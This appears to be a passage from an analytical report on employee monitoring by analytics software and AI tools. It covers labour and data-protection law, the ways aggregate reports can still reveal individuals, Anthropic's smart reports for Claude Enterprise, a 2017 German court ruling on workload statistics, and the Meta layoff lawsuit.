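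| New York warehouse quota law | Sets similar rules | In force since June 2023 |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Bans discriminatory use and requires notice | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Require notice and access to information when software largely replaces human judgement | In force since January 2026, with compliance on automated decisions due by January 2027 |
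| California "No Robo Bosses" bill (SB 7) | Would have banned discipline or dismissal based solely on software | Vetoed in October 2025 |

The notice laws illustrate Aloisi and De Stefano's complaint. A New York insurer must tell new employees in writing that it may monitor their phone, email and internet use, and must get them to acknowledge the notice. The employees learn that they may be monitored, but they can't negotiate about it, and a person who needs the job will sign.

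The warehouse laws show that legislators can regulate targets directly. In California, a large warehouse operator must describe each quota to the worker in writing, along with any penalty for missing it. It may not punish a worker for missing a quota that left no time for meals, rest or the toilet. A worker who suspects that a quota broke these rules can ask for 90 days of personal speed data. A similar law for offices would at least force the insurer to explain how it arrived at 19 claims. But claims handling is harder to regulate this way, because the warehouse rules protect breaks, and a handler under pressure can skip phone calls to customers instead.

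### The employers' objection

Governor Gavin Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 7 included its burden on businesses that use even harmless tools and the privacy rules California was already introducing. BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, makes a similar case. According to Pape's summary, it warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine negotiations between employers and unions. It regards European jobs as generally good and sees labour shortages as the more pressing problem.

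An insurance broker with 30 employees and no personnel department might keep its old software if each new function required a consultation. The UK government accepts that repeated consultation could become difficult for employers and staff representatives, and that delays could deter companies from adopting useful technology. If the definition of monitoring technology is too narrow, companies could design their tools to fall just outside it. Littler, a law firm that advises employers, doubts that the government can write a definition that lasts.

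Employers can also point to laws that already cover excessive pressure. The EU's framework directive on health and safety obliges them to protect workers "in every aspect related to work", and this duty applies to an insurer that demands 13 hours' work in an eight-hour day. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief based on research led by the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, therefore somewhat overstates its case when it describes the harms of AI at work as "largely unaddressed" by existing rules.

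Unions reply that general duties have not been enough. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says experience shows that voluntary measures will not bring the change workers need, and it calls for binding legislation. The health and safety example partly supports this. An inspector can act on the 19-claim target, but somebody has to complain first, and the handlers may not know that the figure comes from a time when half their claims were simple. Requiring employers to explain the target before introducing it would fill that gap without repeating the GDPR.

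In response to the concern that consultation slows adoption, Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. The survey of European workplaces by Burdin and co-authors also supports consultation. Neither finding solves the problem of the small broker, which may have nobody to run a consultation. The UK government mentions lighter versions of the duty that could help, such as limiting it to higher-risk uses, or requiring employers only to inform staff, hear their comments and record how they took them into account. The broker could then install its bookkeeping package without a meeting, while an insurer that wanted to set targets from its event log would have to discuss them with the handlers first.

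## Whether group reports keep individuals out of view

Many employers respond to worries about monitoring by promising to report only on groups, which the UK government's draft principles also favour. The smallest unit in a group report is a team, an office or a department. At the insurer, such a report might show that one office spends 21 minutes on each claim, without mentioning handler B. Whether this keeps B out of view depends on how the company builds the report and what its readers already know.

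### One platform, with names or without

The Celonis demonstration with 143,000 vehicle claims shows figures for claims, variants and waiting times, but no handlers' names. Christl documents that the same platform can also rank named workers by productivity, speed and results. The examples include software that rates what call-centre agents say to customers and software that times factory tasks to the second, as in the paint-line demonstration. Consulting firms such as KPMG, Deloitte and Accenture sell their own applications built on the platform, so what an employer uses may be quite different from what Celonis demonstrates.

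Since Christl did not visit workplaces, the study cannot show that any particular company ranks its call-centre agents this way. Vendors also have a reason to advertise everything a product can do, including functions that few customers switch on. A fund of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, supported the study, but most of the evidence comes from the vendors, so it is hard to dismiss as trade union rhetoric.

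Default settings matter because most users never change them. Celonis' older module searched all columns by default, while an analyst selects the columns for its newer agent. Workers are therefore better off with the newer agent, provided the analyst thinks to leave out the user ID.

### Codes in place of names

Companies that need the user ID can still pseudonymise it, commonly with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can practically convert back. But the same username always produces the same string. If the insurer has 500 employees, anyone with the staff list can hash all 500 usernames in less than a second and look for matches in the log. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops anyone who lacks the key from doing this, so the protection then depends on who holds it.

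A manager can also work out who a code refers to without calculating anything, because people's working patterns differ. Suppose the log covers 40 handlers, and U17 works on vehicle claims, starts at seven in the morning and has no entries between 9 and 20 March. The holiday calendar shows that five handlers were away in those two weeks. Two of them work on vehicle claims, and only one of those two starts at seven. The manager now knows who U17 is and can read the rest of that person's log entries for the year.

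The insurer could issue new codes every day, which would make such patterns much harder to find. But the analyst could then no longer follow one person's workload over a week, which the Australian company in Pika and colleagues' study needed to do to find the employees who slow down when they have too much work.

### Minimum group sizes

Another protection limits the software to reporting on groups above a certain size, say five people. For this to work, the software has to count people, not claims. If it only requires each result to cover at least 50 claims, a result covering 300 claims passes even if one handler closed them all.

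A rule that does count people can still fail when the group changes. Suppose the insurer's analytics agent refuses any question about fewer than five handlers and takes the members of each team from the current staff list. On 31 March a team leader asks for the team's average time per claim in the first quarter. Handler B moves to another office overnight, and on 1 April the team leader asks the same question about the same quarter:

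| Report | Handlers | Claims | Average per claim | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 6 | 3,000 | 21.4 minutes | 64,200 minutes |
| 1 April | 5 | 2,700 | 20.0 minutes | 54,000 minutes |
| Difference | 1 | 300 | 34.0 minutes | 10,200 minutes |

The agent supplied the first two rows, and both reports comply with the rule. The team leader can work out the last row by subtraction. B closed 300 claims in 10,200 minutes, or 34 minutes each, which the rule was supposed to keep private. In general, if a group has N₁ claims with an average of m₁ before a person leaves, and N₂ claims with an average of m₂ afterwards, that person's average is (N₁m₁ − N₂m₂) ÷ (N₁ − N₂). The same subtraction works when somebody joins the team.

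Rounding helps more than one might expect. If the agent reports whole minutes, the two averages become 21 and 20. The exact values could then be from 20.5 to 21.5 and from 19.5 to 20.5, so B's average could be anywhere from 20.5 to 39.5 minutes. The team leader learns very little about B, while an analyst can still detect a two-day delay.

The calculation is exact only because both reports cover the same quarter. A manager who compares March, when B was there, with April, when B was gone, is comparing different claims. Suppose the team closes 1,000 claims in March at an average of 21.4 minutes. In April the other five close 900 slightly harder claims, and their average rises from 20 minutes to 21. The formula then gives (1,000 × 21.4 − 900 × 21) ÷ 100 = 25 minutes for B, which looks as precise as the correct figure but is nine minutes too low. If the April claims had been easier, the formula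 would have given more than 34 minutes.

The insurer could fix each team's membership for the period a report covers, so that B's departure does not change the first-quarter figures. It could also make the agent refuse questions about a group that differs by fewer than five people from one it has already reported on. The agent would then have to track every answer it has given to every manager, since managers can compare their reports.

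The average for a group of five may also reveal one person's figure if that person does most of the work. If one handler closes 900 of a group's 1,000 liability claims at 34 minutes each, and the other four close the remaining 100 at 20 minutes, the group average is 32.6 minutes, close to the first handler's own time. Statistical offices face the same problem in business surveys, where one large firm can dominate an industry's total, so they also check the largest contributor's share. The insurer's agent would need a similar check.

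### Blank cells

Software that enforces a minimum group size may suppress results for smaller groups by leaving them blank, but readers can sometimes work out the missing figures. Suppose a report on an office's 3,000 claims lists 1,900 vehicle claims and 800 home claims, but leaves the liability row empty because a single handler does all the liability work. The reader can subtract to find that the handler processed 300 claims. If the report also gives average times for the other rows and for the whole office, the reader can calculate the handler's average time too.

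The usual remedy is to blank a second row. Without the home figure, the reader knows only that home and liability claims total 1,100. This removes a harmless number to protect a sensitive one, and a table with many small groups loses many harmless numbers this way.

Blanking works best for a printed table, where somebody can check all the numbers together before anyone sees them. An agent answers one question at a time, so a manager may ask for the office total on Monday and for vehicle and home claims on Thursday. Each answer is harmless on its own, but the agent has to apply the rule to the whole series of answers, or the manager can work out the missing number by subtraction.

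### Random noise

A fourth method adds a small random error to each result, so that nobody can trace a precise difference back to one person. Differential privacy is a strict form of this method. It requires that replacing one person's data with somebody else's changes the probability of any possible answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a chosen value. This factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, so a smaller ε is stricter.

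To see what this costs, suppose the agent calculates each handler's average time per claim, caps it at 60 minutes, and reports the mean of these averages for the group. Replacing one handler in a group of n can move the mean by at most 60 ÷ n minutes. The standard recipe draws the error from a bell-like but more sharply peaked distribution, the Laplace distribution, with a scale of (60 ÷ n) ÷ ε. Its standard deviation is the scale times √2. With ε = 1, this gives:

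| Group | Largest effect of one handler | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Team of 6 | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Office of 60 | 1 minute | 1.4 minutes |
| Department of 600 | 0.1 minutes | 0.14 minutes |

The error is negligible for the department, so the insurer can still look for bottlenecks. For the team of six, an error of 14 minutes on an average of about 21 makes the report useless. Noise therefore suits the analysis that vendors say they care about, in which a large sample matters more than any one worker, but it offers little to a team leader who wants to know how a small team is doing.

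The protection also weakens when a question is repeated. If the agent draws a new random error each time, a team leader can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers. This shrinks the error by a factor of √100 = 10, from 14 minutes to 1.4, so the average is close to the exact figure. The ε values of successive answers add up, so 100 answers at ε = 1 come to a total of 100, which is too high to guarantee meaningful protection. A company that wants the guarantee has to set a maximum total in advance and have the agent stop answering once managers reach it. Few managers would accept an agent that stops answering questions about claims partway through the year.

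### Pressure without names

Even a report that reveals nothing about individuals can put pressure on them. Christl calls this group-level control. Celonis' software lets employers compare teams, offices, plants or subcontractors and examine any of them more closely. Employers use such comparisons to monitor each group's managers, whom they expect to pass the pressure on to their workers. The comparisons can also encourage team members to put pressure on one another.

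Suppose the insurer's head office ranks its six claims offices each month and B's office comes last. Nobody has looked up B's average, but the team leader still has to explain the result, and the colleagues who sit next to B know whose claims take longest. They may not know, or may not care, that B receives the complex ones. Minimum group sizes and noise cannot prevent this, because the ranking is correct and names nobody. The insurer can address the problem by comparing only claims of similar difficulty or by not ranking offices.

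A court may also reject a group report, along with the individual data it is based on, if the employer collected those data unlawfully.

### Anthropic's smart reports

A recent product is a test case for several of these protections. On 28 October 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced smart reports for Claude Enterprise, the version of its AI assistant Claude for large organisations. Although the reports analyse how employees use Claude rather than how claims move through an insurer, they raise the same question, because an AI turns records of people's work into a report about a group.

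According to Anthropic's help page *Get started with smart reports*, an administrator, or someone else with permission to view usage data, chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to include, and can add questions for Claude to answer. Claude then reads a sample of the team's sessions, sorts them into types of work, and calculates what each type cost. The report also lists where people got stuck, for example because a tool failed or they had to redo work repeatedly.

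A reader can click on a type of work in the group figures to see the individual sessions, ranked by cost, each with a one-paragraph summary, its date, the product used and the kind of output. The reader can also download the report with these details. The company offers each organisation ten free reports a month, and the function is off by default.

According to *Alerta de privacidad en el trabajo* (2026), a report by the Argentine news site El Destape, identifying employees is a separate option that is also off by default. If the organisation allows it, the reports show the word "User" instead of a name, but authorised readers can reveal the name and the session's identifier, and the system records each time they do so. Under a heading for inefficiencies, the reports also cover sessions without a usable result and sessions that Claude classes as personal. They give the number and cost of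 these sessions but no summaries.

According to *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei, Anthropic bars questions to the tool about topics including health, religion, union activity, harassment complaints and employees' private lives. According to the help page, sessions on restricted topics count only towards the totals and get no summary. For personal conversations, the tool's report also leaves out the individual sessions and names.

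Anthropic says the reports are meant to show companies what their teams achieve with Claude, so they can spread useful methods and plan their spending. According to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), owners can let team leaders run reports on their own groups, so those closest to the work can act on the findings. An engineer at the website builder Wix, which uses the tool, says each of its reports draws on tens of thousands of sessions. At that scale, a reader looking for common problems has little reason to care about any one session.

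A team leader with eight people can sometimes identify an employee from a report that shows no names. If a session summary says that somebody drafted a reply to a garage that disputed a hail-damage estimate, and gives the date, the team leader knows who had that claim. Hiding names protects employees from a stranger in head office, but hardly from the manager who assigns their work. Letting the people closest to the work run the reports is sensible for improving the work, but it also shows the summaries to the readers most likely to recognise whose work they describe.

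The ranking by cost could be as misleading as the ranking by speed. B's complex claims probably need longer sessions with Claude than A's simple ones, so B's sessions would appear near the top of the list. Since Claude reads only a sample, the report might also include twelve of B's sessions and three of A's by chance. A manager would learn almost nothing about either handler from comparing them this way.

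### Limits in the software and limits on paper

Anthropic's help page states that smart reports "aren't designed and should not be used for evaluating individual performance" or for employment decisions. An instruction like this differs from a limit that the software enforces, and some of the product's protections fall between the two:

| Limit | What enforces it | How an individual can still come into view |
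|---|---|---|
| The function is off at first | The software | The organisation switches it on |
| Team leaders see only the groups assigned to them | The software | They know the people in those groups |
| Reports hide names | A setting, with a record of each look-up | Authorised readers reveal names, or guess them from the summaries |
| Personal conversations get no summary | Claude's judgement of what a session is about | Claude mistakes a personal session for work |
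| No evaluation of individuals | An instruction to the customer | A manager reads the report and remembers it |

Claude's judgement is more useful than an instruction because it applies whether or not the manager cooperates. But a classifier makes mistakes that a fixed rule would not. For example, an employee might ask Claude to reword an email about switching shifts and mention chemotherapy as the reason. That message is both work-related and private, so it is hard to classify, whereas deleting a column from the data requires no judgement about what a message contains.

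The instruction against evaluating individuals has some legal weight. The EU's AI Act treats AI systems intended for evaluating workers' performance as high-risk, which brings extra duties, and the classification depends largely on the vendor's stated purpose. An employer who uses a general reporting tool to rate its staff anyway may take on duties that would otherwise fall on the maker. A careful legal department therefore has a reason to follow the instruction, but a team leader can still open the report before an appraisal meeting.

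Companies also have a motive to ignore such instructions. 何 reports that a former Meta employee accused the company of using AI to rate staff productivity and of tracking how much AI each person used, as grounds for layoffs. The allegation concerns Meta's own systems, not Anthropic's product, but it suggests why workers might doubt that employers will use figures on their AI use only to plan budgets.

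### The reaction

The Austrian trade union federation (ÖGB) responded within ten days with *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), in which its digitalisation expert Sebastian Klocker warns that AI must not become a digital overseer at work. He says unions have to look especially closely when a company stresses that it did not design a system to monitor individuals, since employers could still use it that way. The federation also objects that the reports can class an employee's use of AI as inefficient or private, and that some settings allow the results to be attributed to individuals.

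ÖGB wants employers to inform and involve works councils before they buy such software. It also wants to ban the use of AI for permanent monitoring of performance and behaviour, and to require each employer to tell employees which data it analyses and why. It lists recording work output through the tools people use as one of the controls that already need a works agreement in Austria. Whether smart reports count as such a control would depend partly on their settings, which a works council could negotiate. An agreement might keep the option to identify employees switched off and allow only people who don't manage the team to see its reports.

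Journalists have been harsher. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, doubts that the anonymisation will hold, because others had easily used common language models to identify people in an earlier set of "anonymised" Anthropic data. The comparison is partly fair, since a language model can pick up clues in a text that a human reader would miss, and those clues remain after the author's name is removed. But an employer rarely needs to identify people this way, because it can ask the product for the name once it has enabled the option.

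Wilkins also connects the launch to Anthropic's planned IPO and its dependence on corporate customers, who reportedly bring in 80% of its business. Those customers, rather than their employees, decide which features to pay for, which is a reason to expect vendors to offer names as an option even where they advise against using them to judge people. The article's title goes too far, though, because managers get short summaries of sampled sessions, not the chats themselves.

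The record of look-ups comes closest of the protections to dealing with a curious manager, because the manager's questions would otherwise leave no evidence. It deters people only if somebody with a reason to object reads it. If it goes to the administrators who can reveal the names, they would be checking themselves. A works council or a data protection officer could read it instead and ask the team leader why B's name came up three times in the week before the appraisals.

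## Whether monitoring matters when no formal decision follows

The team leader who looked up B's name three times may never act on the result, in which case B's job, pay and personnel file stay the same. Lawyers disagree about whether B has still suffered a harm that the law should address. Some rules, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, apply only once someone or something makes a decision about a person. The German Federal Labour Court went further in April 2017, when it struck down an insurer's workload statistics and held that constant measurement can violate workers' rights on its own.

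### A report that was usually blank

The case, 1 ABR 46/15, concerned an insurance company with 38 claims offices across Germany. In each office, handlers worked in groups under a team leader, answering calls, dealing with the post and managing claims. After a works agreement on process optimisation in the claims department ended, the company and the general works council could not agree on a new one. In June 2012 a conciliation committee imposed a scheme of weekly "workload statistics". The works council challenged the scheme and lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled in its favour almost five years after the scheme was imposed.

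The company had a sensible reason for wanting the statistics. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 25. April 2017* (2017), which reprints much of the scheme, a handler who answered many calls also processed colleagues' post, and so could fall behind. A team leader could see the backlog, but not whether it came from uneven distribution of work or from slow work.

At the end of each working week, the software calculated figures for every handler over the past week, four weeks and 26 weeks. The six main figures included cases handled, calls answered and tasks overdue. Others helped to explain them, such as average call length, time spent on follow-up work, and how often the phone system had logged a handler off for not picking up. The software compared each figure with the average of the handler's group. Each figure had its own threshold, for example 20% for cases handled and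 10% for overdue tasks.

A handler's report was blank unless at least one main figure differed from the group average by more than its threshold, and then it showed only the figures that had crossed their thresholds. The team leader and the handler could open it at the same time. If the same deviation appeared in six four-week reports in a row, the head of the office received an automatic email that named the group but not the handler.

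The software locked each report after 12 or 26 weeks, and the company had to delete all personal data within 400 days. The rules allowed only a fixed list of reports. They also stated that a deviation alone did not count against anyone. If it persisted over 26 weeks, the team leader had to discuss with the handler whether it needed correcting and whether they could correct it without overloading the handler.

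Few works councils get this many safeguards into an agreement, and the court still declared the whole scheme invalid.

### The court's objections

The court accepted that an employer may find out which workers are overloaded and why, but it doubted that these statistics could show this. They counted finished tasks regardless of how difficult the tasks were or how well the handler had done them, so they measured output, not workload. The scheme provided for weighting the cases handled but contained no rules for doing so. When the judges asked at the hearing, neither side could say that the figures would show why one handler differed from another.

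If a simple claim takes 10 minutes and a complex one takes 40, Handler A, with an even mix of the two, closes 96 claims in a 40-hour week. Handler B, who gets two complex claims for every simple one, works just as fast but closes 80.

The judges also saw no reason why the company had not taken samples instead of measuring everybody all the time. They still assumed in the company's favour that the statistics were necessary. They rejected the works council's argument that team leaders could already see enough, because the existing system showed only the current day's tasks.

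The scheme failed at the last step of the proportionality test, where a court weighs the intrusion against the reasons for it. The software recorded nearly every step of the handlers' work throughout their working hours and compared them with their colleagues every week. Handlers therefore had to try not to stand out in any important area of their work, or risk a talk with the team leader or worse. The court saw this as a serious and lasting pressure to conform.

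The company replied that only a few people could see the reports and that their use was limited. The court was not persuaded, because the immediate superior always saw the deviations. Deleting old reports did not help the company's case, since the software produced new ones every week. The clause that a deviation was no mark against anyone did not help either, because the deviation alone was enough to make a handler stand out. A team leader who opens a normally blank report and finds figures in it has already learned something about the handler, even if the rules don't count those figures against them.

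The judges inferred this pressure from the design of the scheme and cited no evidence of how the handlers experienced it, which weakens the ruling. The Hannover administrative court, which heard from works council chairs at Amazon, concluded six years later that constant scanning did not put workers under permanent pressure. But one of the Federal Labour Court's arguments, that handlers could not tell how much work was enough, does not depend on how they felt.

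### A threshold that moves

The company argued that handlers knew their group and could judge their own performance. The court disagreed. The threshold depended on the group's average, which the software calculated only after the week ended, and handlers had no influence over who was in the group.

Here is an invented group of five, with the scheme's 20% threshold for cases handled:

| Handler | Cases in week 1 | Compared with average | Cases in week 2 | Compared with average |
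|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80 | −17% | 80 | −23% (shown) |
| D | 100 | +4% | 140 | +35% (shown) |
| E | 95 | −1% | 95 | −9% |
| F | 100 | +4% | 100 | −4% |
| G | 105 | +9% | 105 | +1% |
| Group average | 96 | | 104 | |

In the first week, C is 16 cases, or 17%, below the average of 96, so the report stays blank. In the second week, D closes 40 more cases, which raises the average by 40 ÷ 5 = 8. C has done nothing differently but is now 24 cases, or 23%, below the average of 104, so the team leader sees C's figure.

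A handler appears in the report as too slow when they close fewer than 80% of the average number of cases. C could have stayed out of the report in the second week by closing 84 cases, but could not have known this before the week ended. If C closes 84 the following week, and E, F and G get nervous and close ten more each, the average rises to 110.8. C is then 24% below average and appears in the report again.

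D may not have worked any harder either. At the speed assumed above, a handler who gets three simple claims for every complex one closes 137 a week. C can therefore end up in the report because somebody changed the mix of claims in D's queue.

The court also pointed out that the reports could mislead the team leader. Suppose one handler is 21% below average on cases handled and slightly better than average on everything else. The report shows only the 21%. Another handler is 19% below average on both cases handled and calls answered, and 9% below on new claims opened, where the threshold is 10%. That handler's report is blank, although they are probably the one who needs help.

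### Narrower surveys

The court did not rule out measuring individuals. It suggested that the conciliation committee could have limited the measurement to a fixed period and, for example, to offices whose productivity clearly differed from the average or from what the company expected. Handlers in offices without a problem would then not be measured, and those who were measured would know when it would end.

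The company needs figures for each office to choose among them, but the court also struck down the scheme's reports on groups, offices and regions. These reports relied on the same records of individual handlers, and the software removed the names only when displaying results. A company that deletes the user IDs from its event log before the analysis would have a better case. It could use process mining to find an office where claims wait unusually long for approval, then study that office's handlers for four weeks if the cause remained unclear.

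It is less clear how the ruling applies to an analytics agent. The workload statistics evaluated every handler every week, whereas an agent evaluates a handler only when a manager asks, so an employer could argue that there is no constant evaluation and therefore no constant pressure. But the scheme had a fixed list of reports, and the handlers could open their own. A handler whose manager uses an agent does not know whether the manager has asked about them or what the answer was. The court's reasoning about uncertainty would apply at least as strongly here, though other judges might limit the ruling to regular reports.

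People who sell workplace software tend to judge monitoring by whether it is used to punish workers. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the survey software company Qualtrics, contrasts monitoring, which is often secret and punitive, with "listening", which employers disclose and aggregate. The workload statistics fit neither description. The employer disclosed them and promised not to hold them against anyone, but they were about individuals. The court considered that enough to make them a serious intrusion.

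### Decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the worker can demand that a human look at the case and can contest the decision.

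If a manager reads "34 minutes" and gives B a poor appraisal, Article 22 may still apply if the manager does little more than sign. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by somebody with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal found that Uber had closed several drivers' accounts by automated decision, because human involvement was little more than symbolic.

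The EU Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a woman's loan application after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

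The court held that the score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that people could otherwise lack legal protection, because the lender that makes the decision often does not know how the credit agency calculated the score, and the agency, which does know, could say that it had decided nothing. In February 2025 the court added, in a case about an Austrian credit agency (C-203/22), that the person is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

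An employer's ranking could count as a decision in the same way. If the insurer buys performance scores from a vendor and dismisses the people with the lowest ones, it is drawing strongly on those scores to end a contract. B could then ask how the vendor calculated them and learn that the calculation ignored complexity. The ruling gives no percentage for "strongly", however. The German court that had referred the case reported that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, and few managers follow a ranking that closely. The possible consequences of B's 34 minutes therefore differ a good deal in law:

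| What happens next | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software cancels B's bonus because the figure is above 30 | Probably, if the bonus is large enough to matter |
| The personnel department dismisses whoever ranks last, without checking anything else | Probably, because the human involvement is a formality |
| The team leader reads a sample of B's files and then gives B a poor appraisal | Probably not, because a person weighed the evidence |
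| The team leader stops offering B interesting projects | Probably not, because the effect is too small or too hard to prove |
| Nobody acts, but B hears about the ranking and skips lunch to catch up | No, because there is no decision |

The last two rows describe the most likely results of drift. The GDPR's other rules, such as purpose limitation, still apply in both cases, but the rights to human review and to contest the outcome do not. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would loosen Article 22. As first proposed, it would let an employer rely on an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

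### The AI Act's rules for employers

The EU's AI Act can apply before any decision is made, because it classifies systems by their intended use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which bring duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Point 4(b) covers AI systems intended for decisions about promotion, dismissal or other terms of work, and for allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. It also covers systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. A vendor whose AI system is intended only for monitoring and evaluation must follow the high-risk rules even if nobody's pay or job depends on the results. The Act's preamble explains the category by these systems' effect on people's careers and livelihoods, but adds that monitoring can undermine their rights to data protection and privacy.

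Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a human who then makes the assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. The Act takes the term "profiling" from the GDPR, where it means automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work. Vendors of analytics agents could be expected to rely on the exemption, since their products produce figures and leave the decision to a manager, but an agent sold for ranking claims handlers by speed is profiling them. The exemption is therefore of little use for software that evaluates individuals, though it could still cover a tool that only sorts appraisal forms by department.

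Most process mining products never reach Article 6(3), because their vendors sell them for studying processes. Under the Act, a product's intended purpose is what the vendor states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a vendor's brochure shows an AI tool ranking call-centre agents by name, a contract clause forbidding this will not help the vendor much. If the vendor consistently advises against such use, as Anthropic does for its smart reports, the product as sold stays outside point 4(b).

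But under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider instead of the vendor. An insurer that used such a product to rate its handlers would have to set up a risk management system, write the technical documentation, assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. The original vendor must normally provide information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. An insurer that ignored such a warning would have to document a language model it did not build and cannot inspect.

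It is unclear whether one question from a team leader changes the system's purpose. The company may have forbidden such questions, and the Act has no test for how often people must misuse a tool before the misuse becomes its purpose.

Employers that openly use a high-risk system have lighter duties than its provider. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its automatic records for at least six months. They must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it. From this notice, B would have learned that the ranking existed, but would not have gained a right to refuse it. The AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, also requires a decision, one that the employer bases on the system's output and that has legal or similarly significant effects on the worker.

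These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but earlier that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already on the market by then mostly stay exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so vendors have a reason to launch early.

Since February 2025, employers have been banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies regardless of what they do with the result. The Commission's guidelines count the way a person types as biometric data, but not the content of the text. A task mining program would therefore break the rule if it guessed from how a clerk types that the clerk was stressed, but not if it drew the same conclusion from the content of the clerk's emails.

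The Act leaves out simpler software, so a dashboard that divides working time by the number of claims, using a formula an analyst wrote, can show the same manager the same 34 minutes without triggering any of these duties.

### The lawsuit against Meta

A current American case shows how hard it can be to connect monitoring with a decision, even when there clearly is one. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of them sued anonymously in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 13 July. They allege that the company used AI systems to choose whom to lay off, and that this disadvantaged people who had taken medical, parental or family leave.

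According to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), the systems named in the complaint include an internal AI assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' messages and documents, and dashboards showing how much AI each person used. The plaintiffs also describe productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and emails. They say Meta did not pause these systems while people were on leave.

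*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that the complaint describes some of Meta's scores as ones that people on leave cannot accumulate "by design". If that is true, people who take leave would appear less productive than colleagues who work at the same rate. Suppose a score counts the documents a person finishes in 26 weeks, and everybody finishes ten a week. Someone who works the whole period reaches 260, while a colleague who takes 12 weeks of parental leave reaches 140 and appears 46% less productive. Dividing by the weeks worked would give ten for both. The plaintiffs' lawyers add that such scoring harms women more than men, because women take more leave for pregnancy and care. The law firm Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* notes that the lawsuit has proved nothing yet, but advises employers to ask what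 their neutral figures measure.

Meta denies the allegations. A director in its personnel department stated under oath that managers had selected people by documented criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, location and skills. She said that AI made no selection decisions and that taking leave had played no part. The plaintiffs allege that AI tools also helped to produce the past performance ratings, which leaves some room for dispute about that criterion.

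Separately, Meta began installing a program on its American employees' computers in April 2026 to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for training AI agents, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Meta would not use the data for performance reviews, as The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reports. The program does not prove that the alleged scores exist. Wiessner's analysis for Reuters, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, describes the lawsuit in detail without connecting it to the program. Workers who know that the program exists have only the company's word for what happens to the data, as the German handlers did with the clause saying that a deviation would not count against them.

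In July Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs while the dispute went to private arbitration, which the employees had agreed to in their contracts. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits", but not that the plaintiffs were likely to win. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he thought money could later repair four of the five harms the plaintiffs had named, including lost health insurance and share awards. He took the fifth more seriously, because four plaintiffs held work visas through Meta and might have to leave the country within 60 days. He ordered Meta to explain how it had selected those four.

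The main obstacle was evidence, because the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened", as Orrick wrote, and he had to accept Meta's account when they could not rebut it. Their lawyers publicly asked current and former employees to provide information. According to Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, the judge said at a hearing on 24 August that he would probably not grant a longer-lasting order either, and that the plaintiffs could ask an arbitrator for an independent audit of the layoffs. Arbitration is confidential, so even if an auditor found a biased score, other employees with the same score might never hear of it.

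The works council in the German case could challenge the written rules of the scheme, so it did not have to find a handler who had lost something or prove what a team leader had been thinking. The Meta plaintiffs may turn out to be wrong about how the company chose them. But when a law applies only to decisions, workers have to work out from outside how a decision was made, and if their employer has only looked at their figures and written nothing down, they have no decision or record to examine.

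## What performance monitoring does to workers and their work

Researchers have compared electronically monitored workers with unmonitored ones. On average, the monitored workers are slightly more stressed, slightly less satisfied and no more productive, though results vary a good deal between workplaces.

### How common monitoring is

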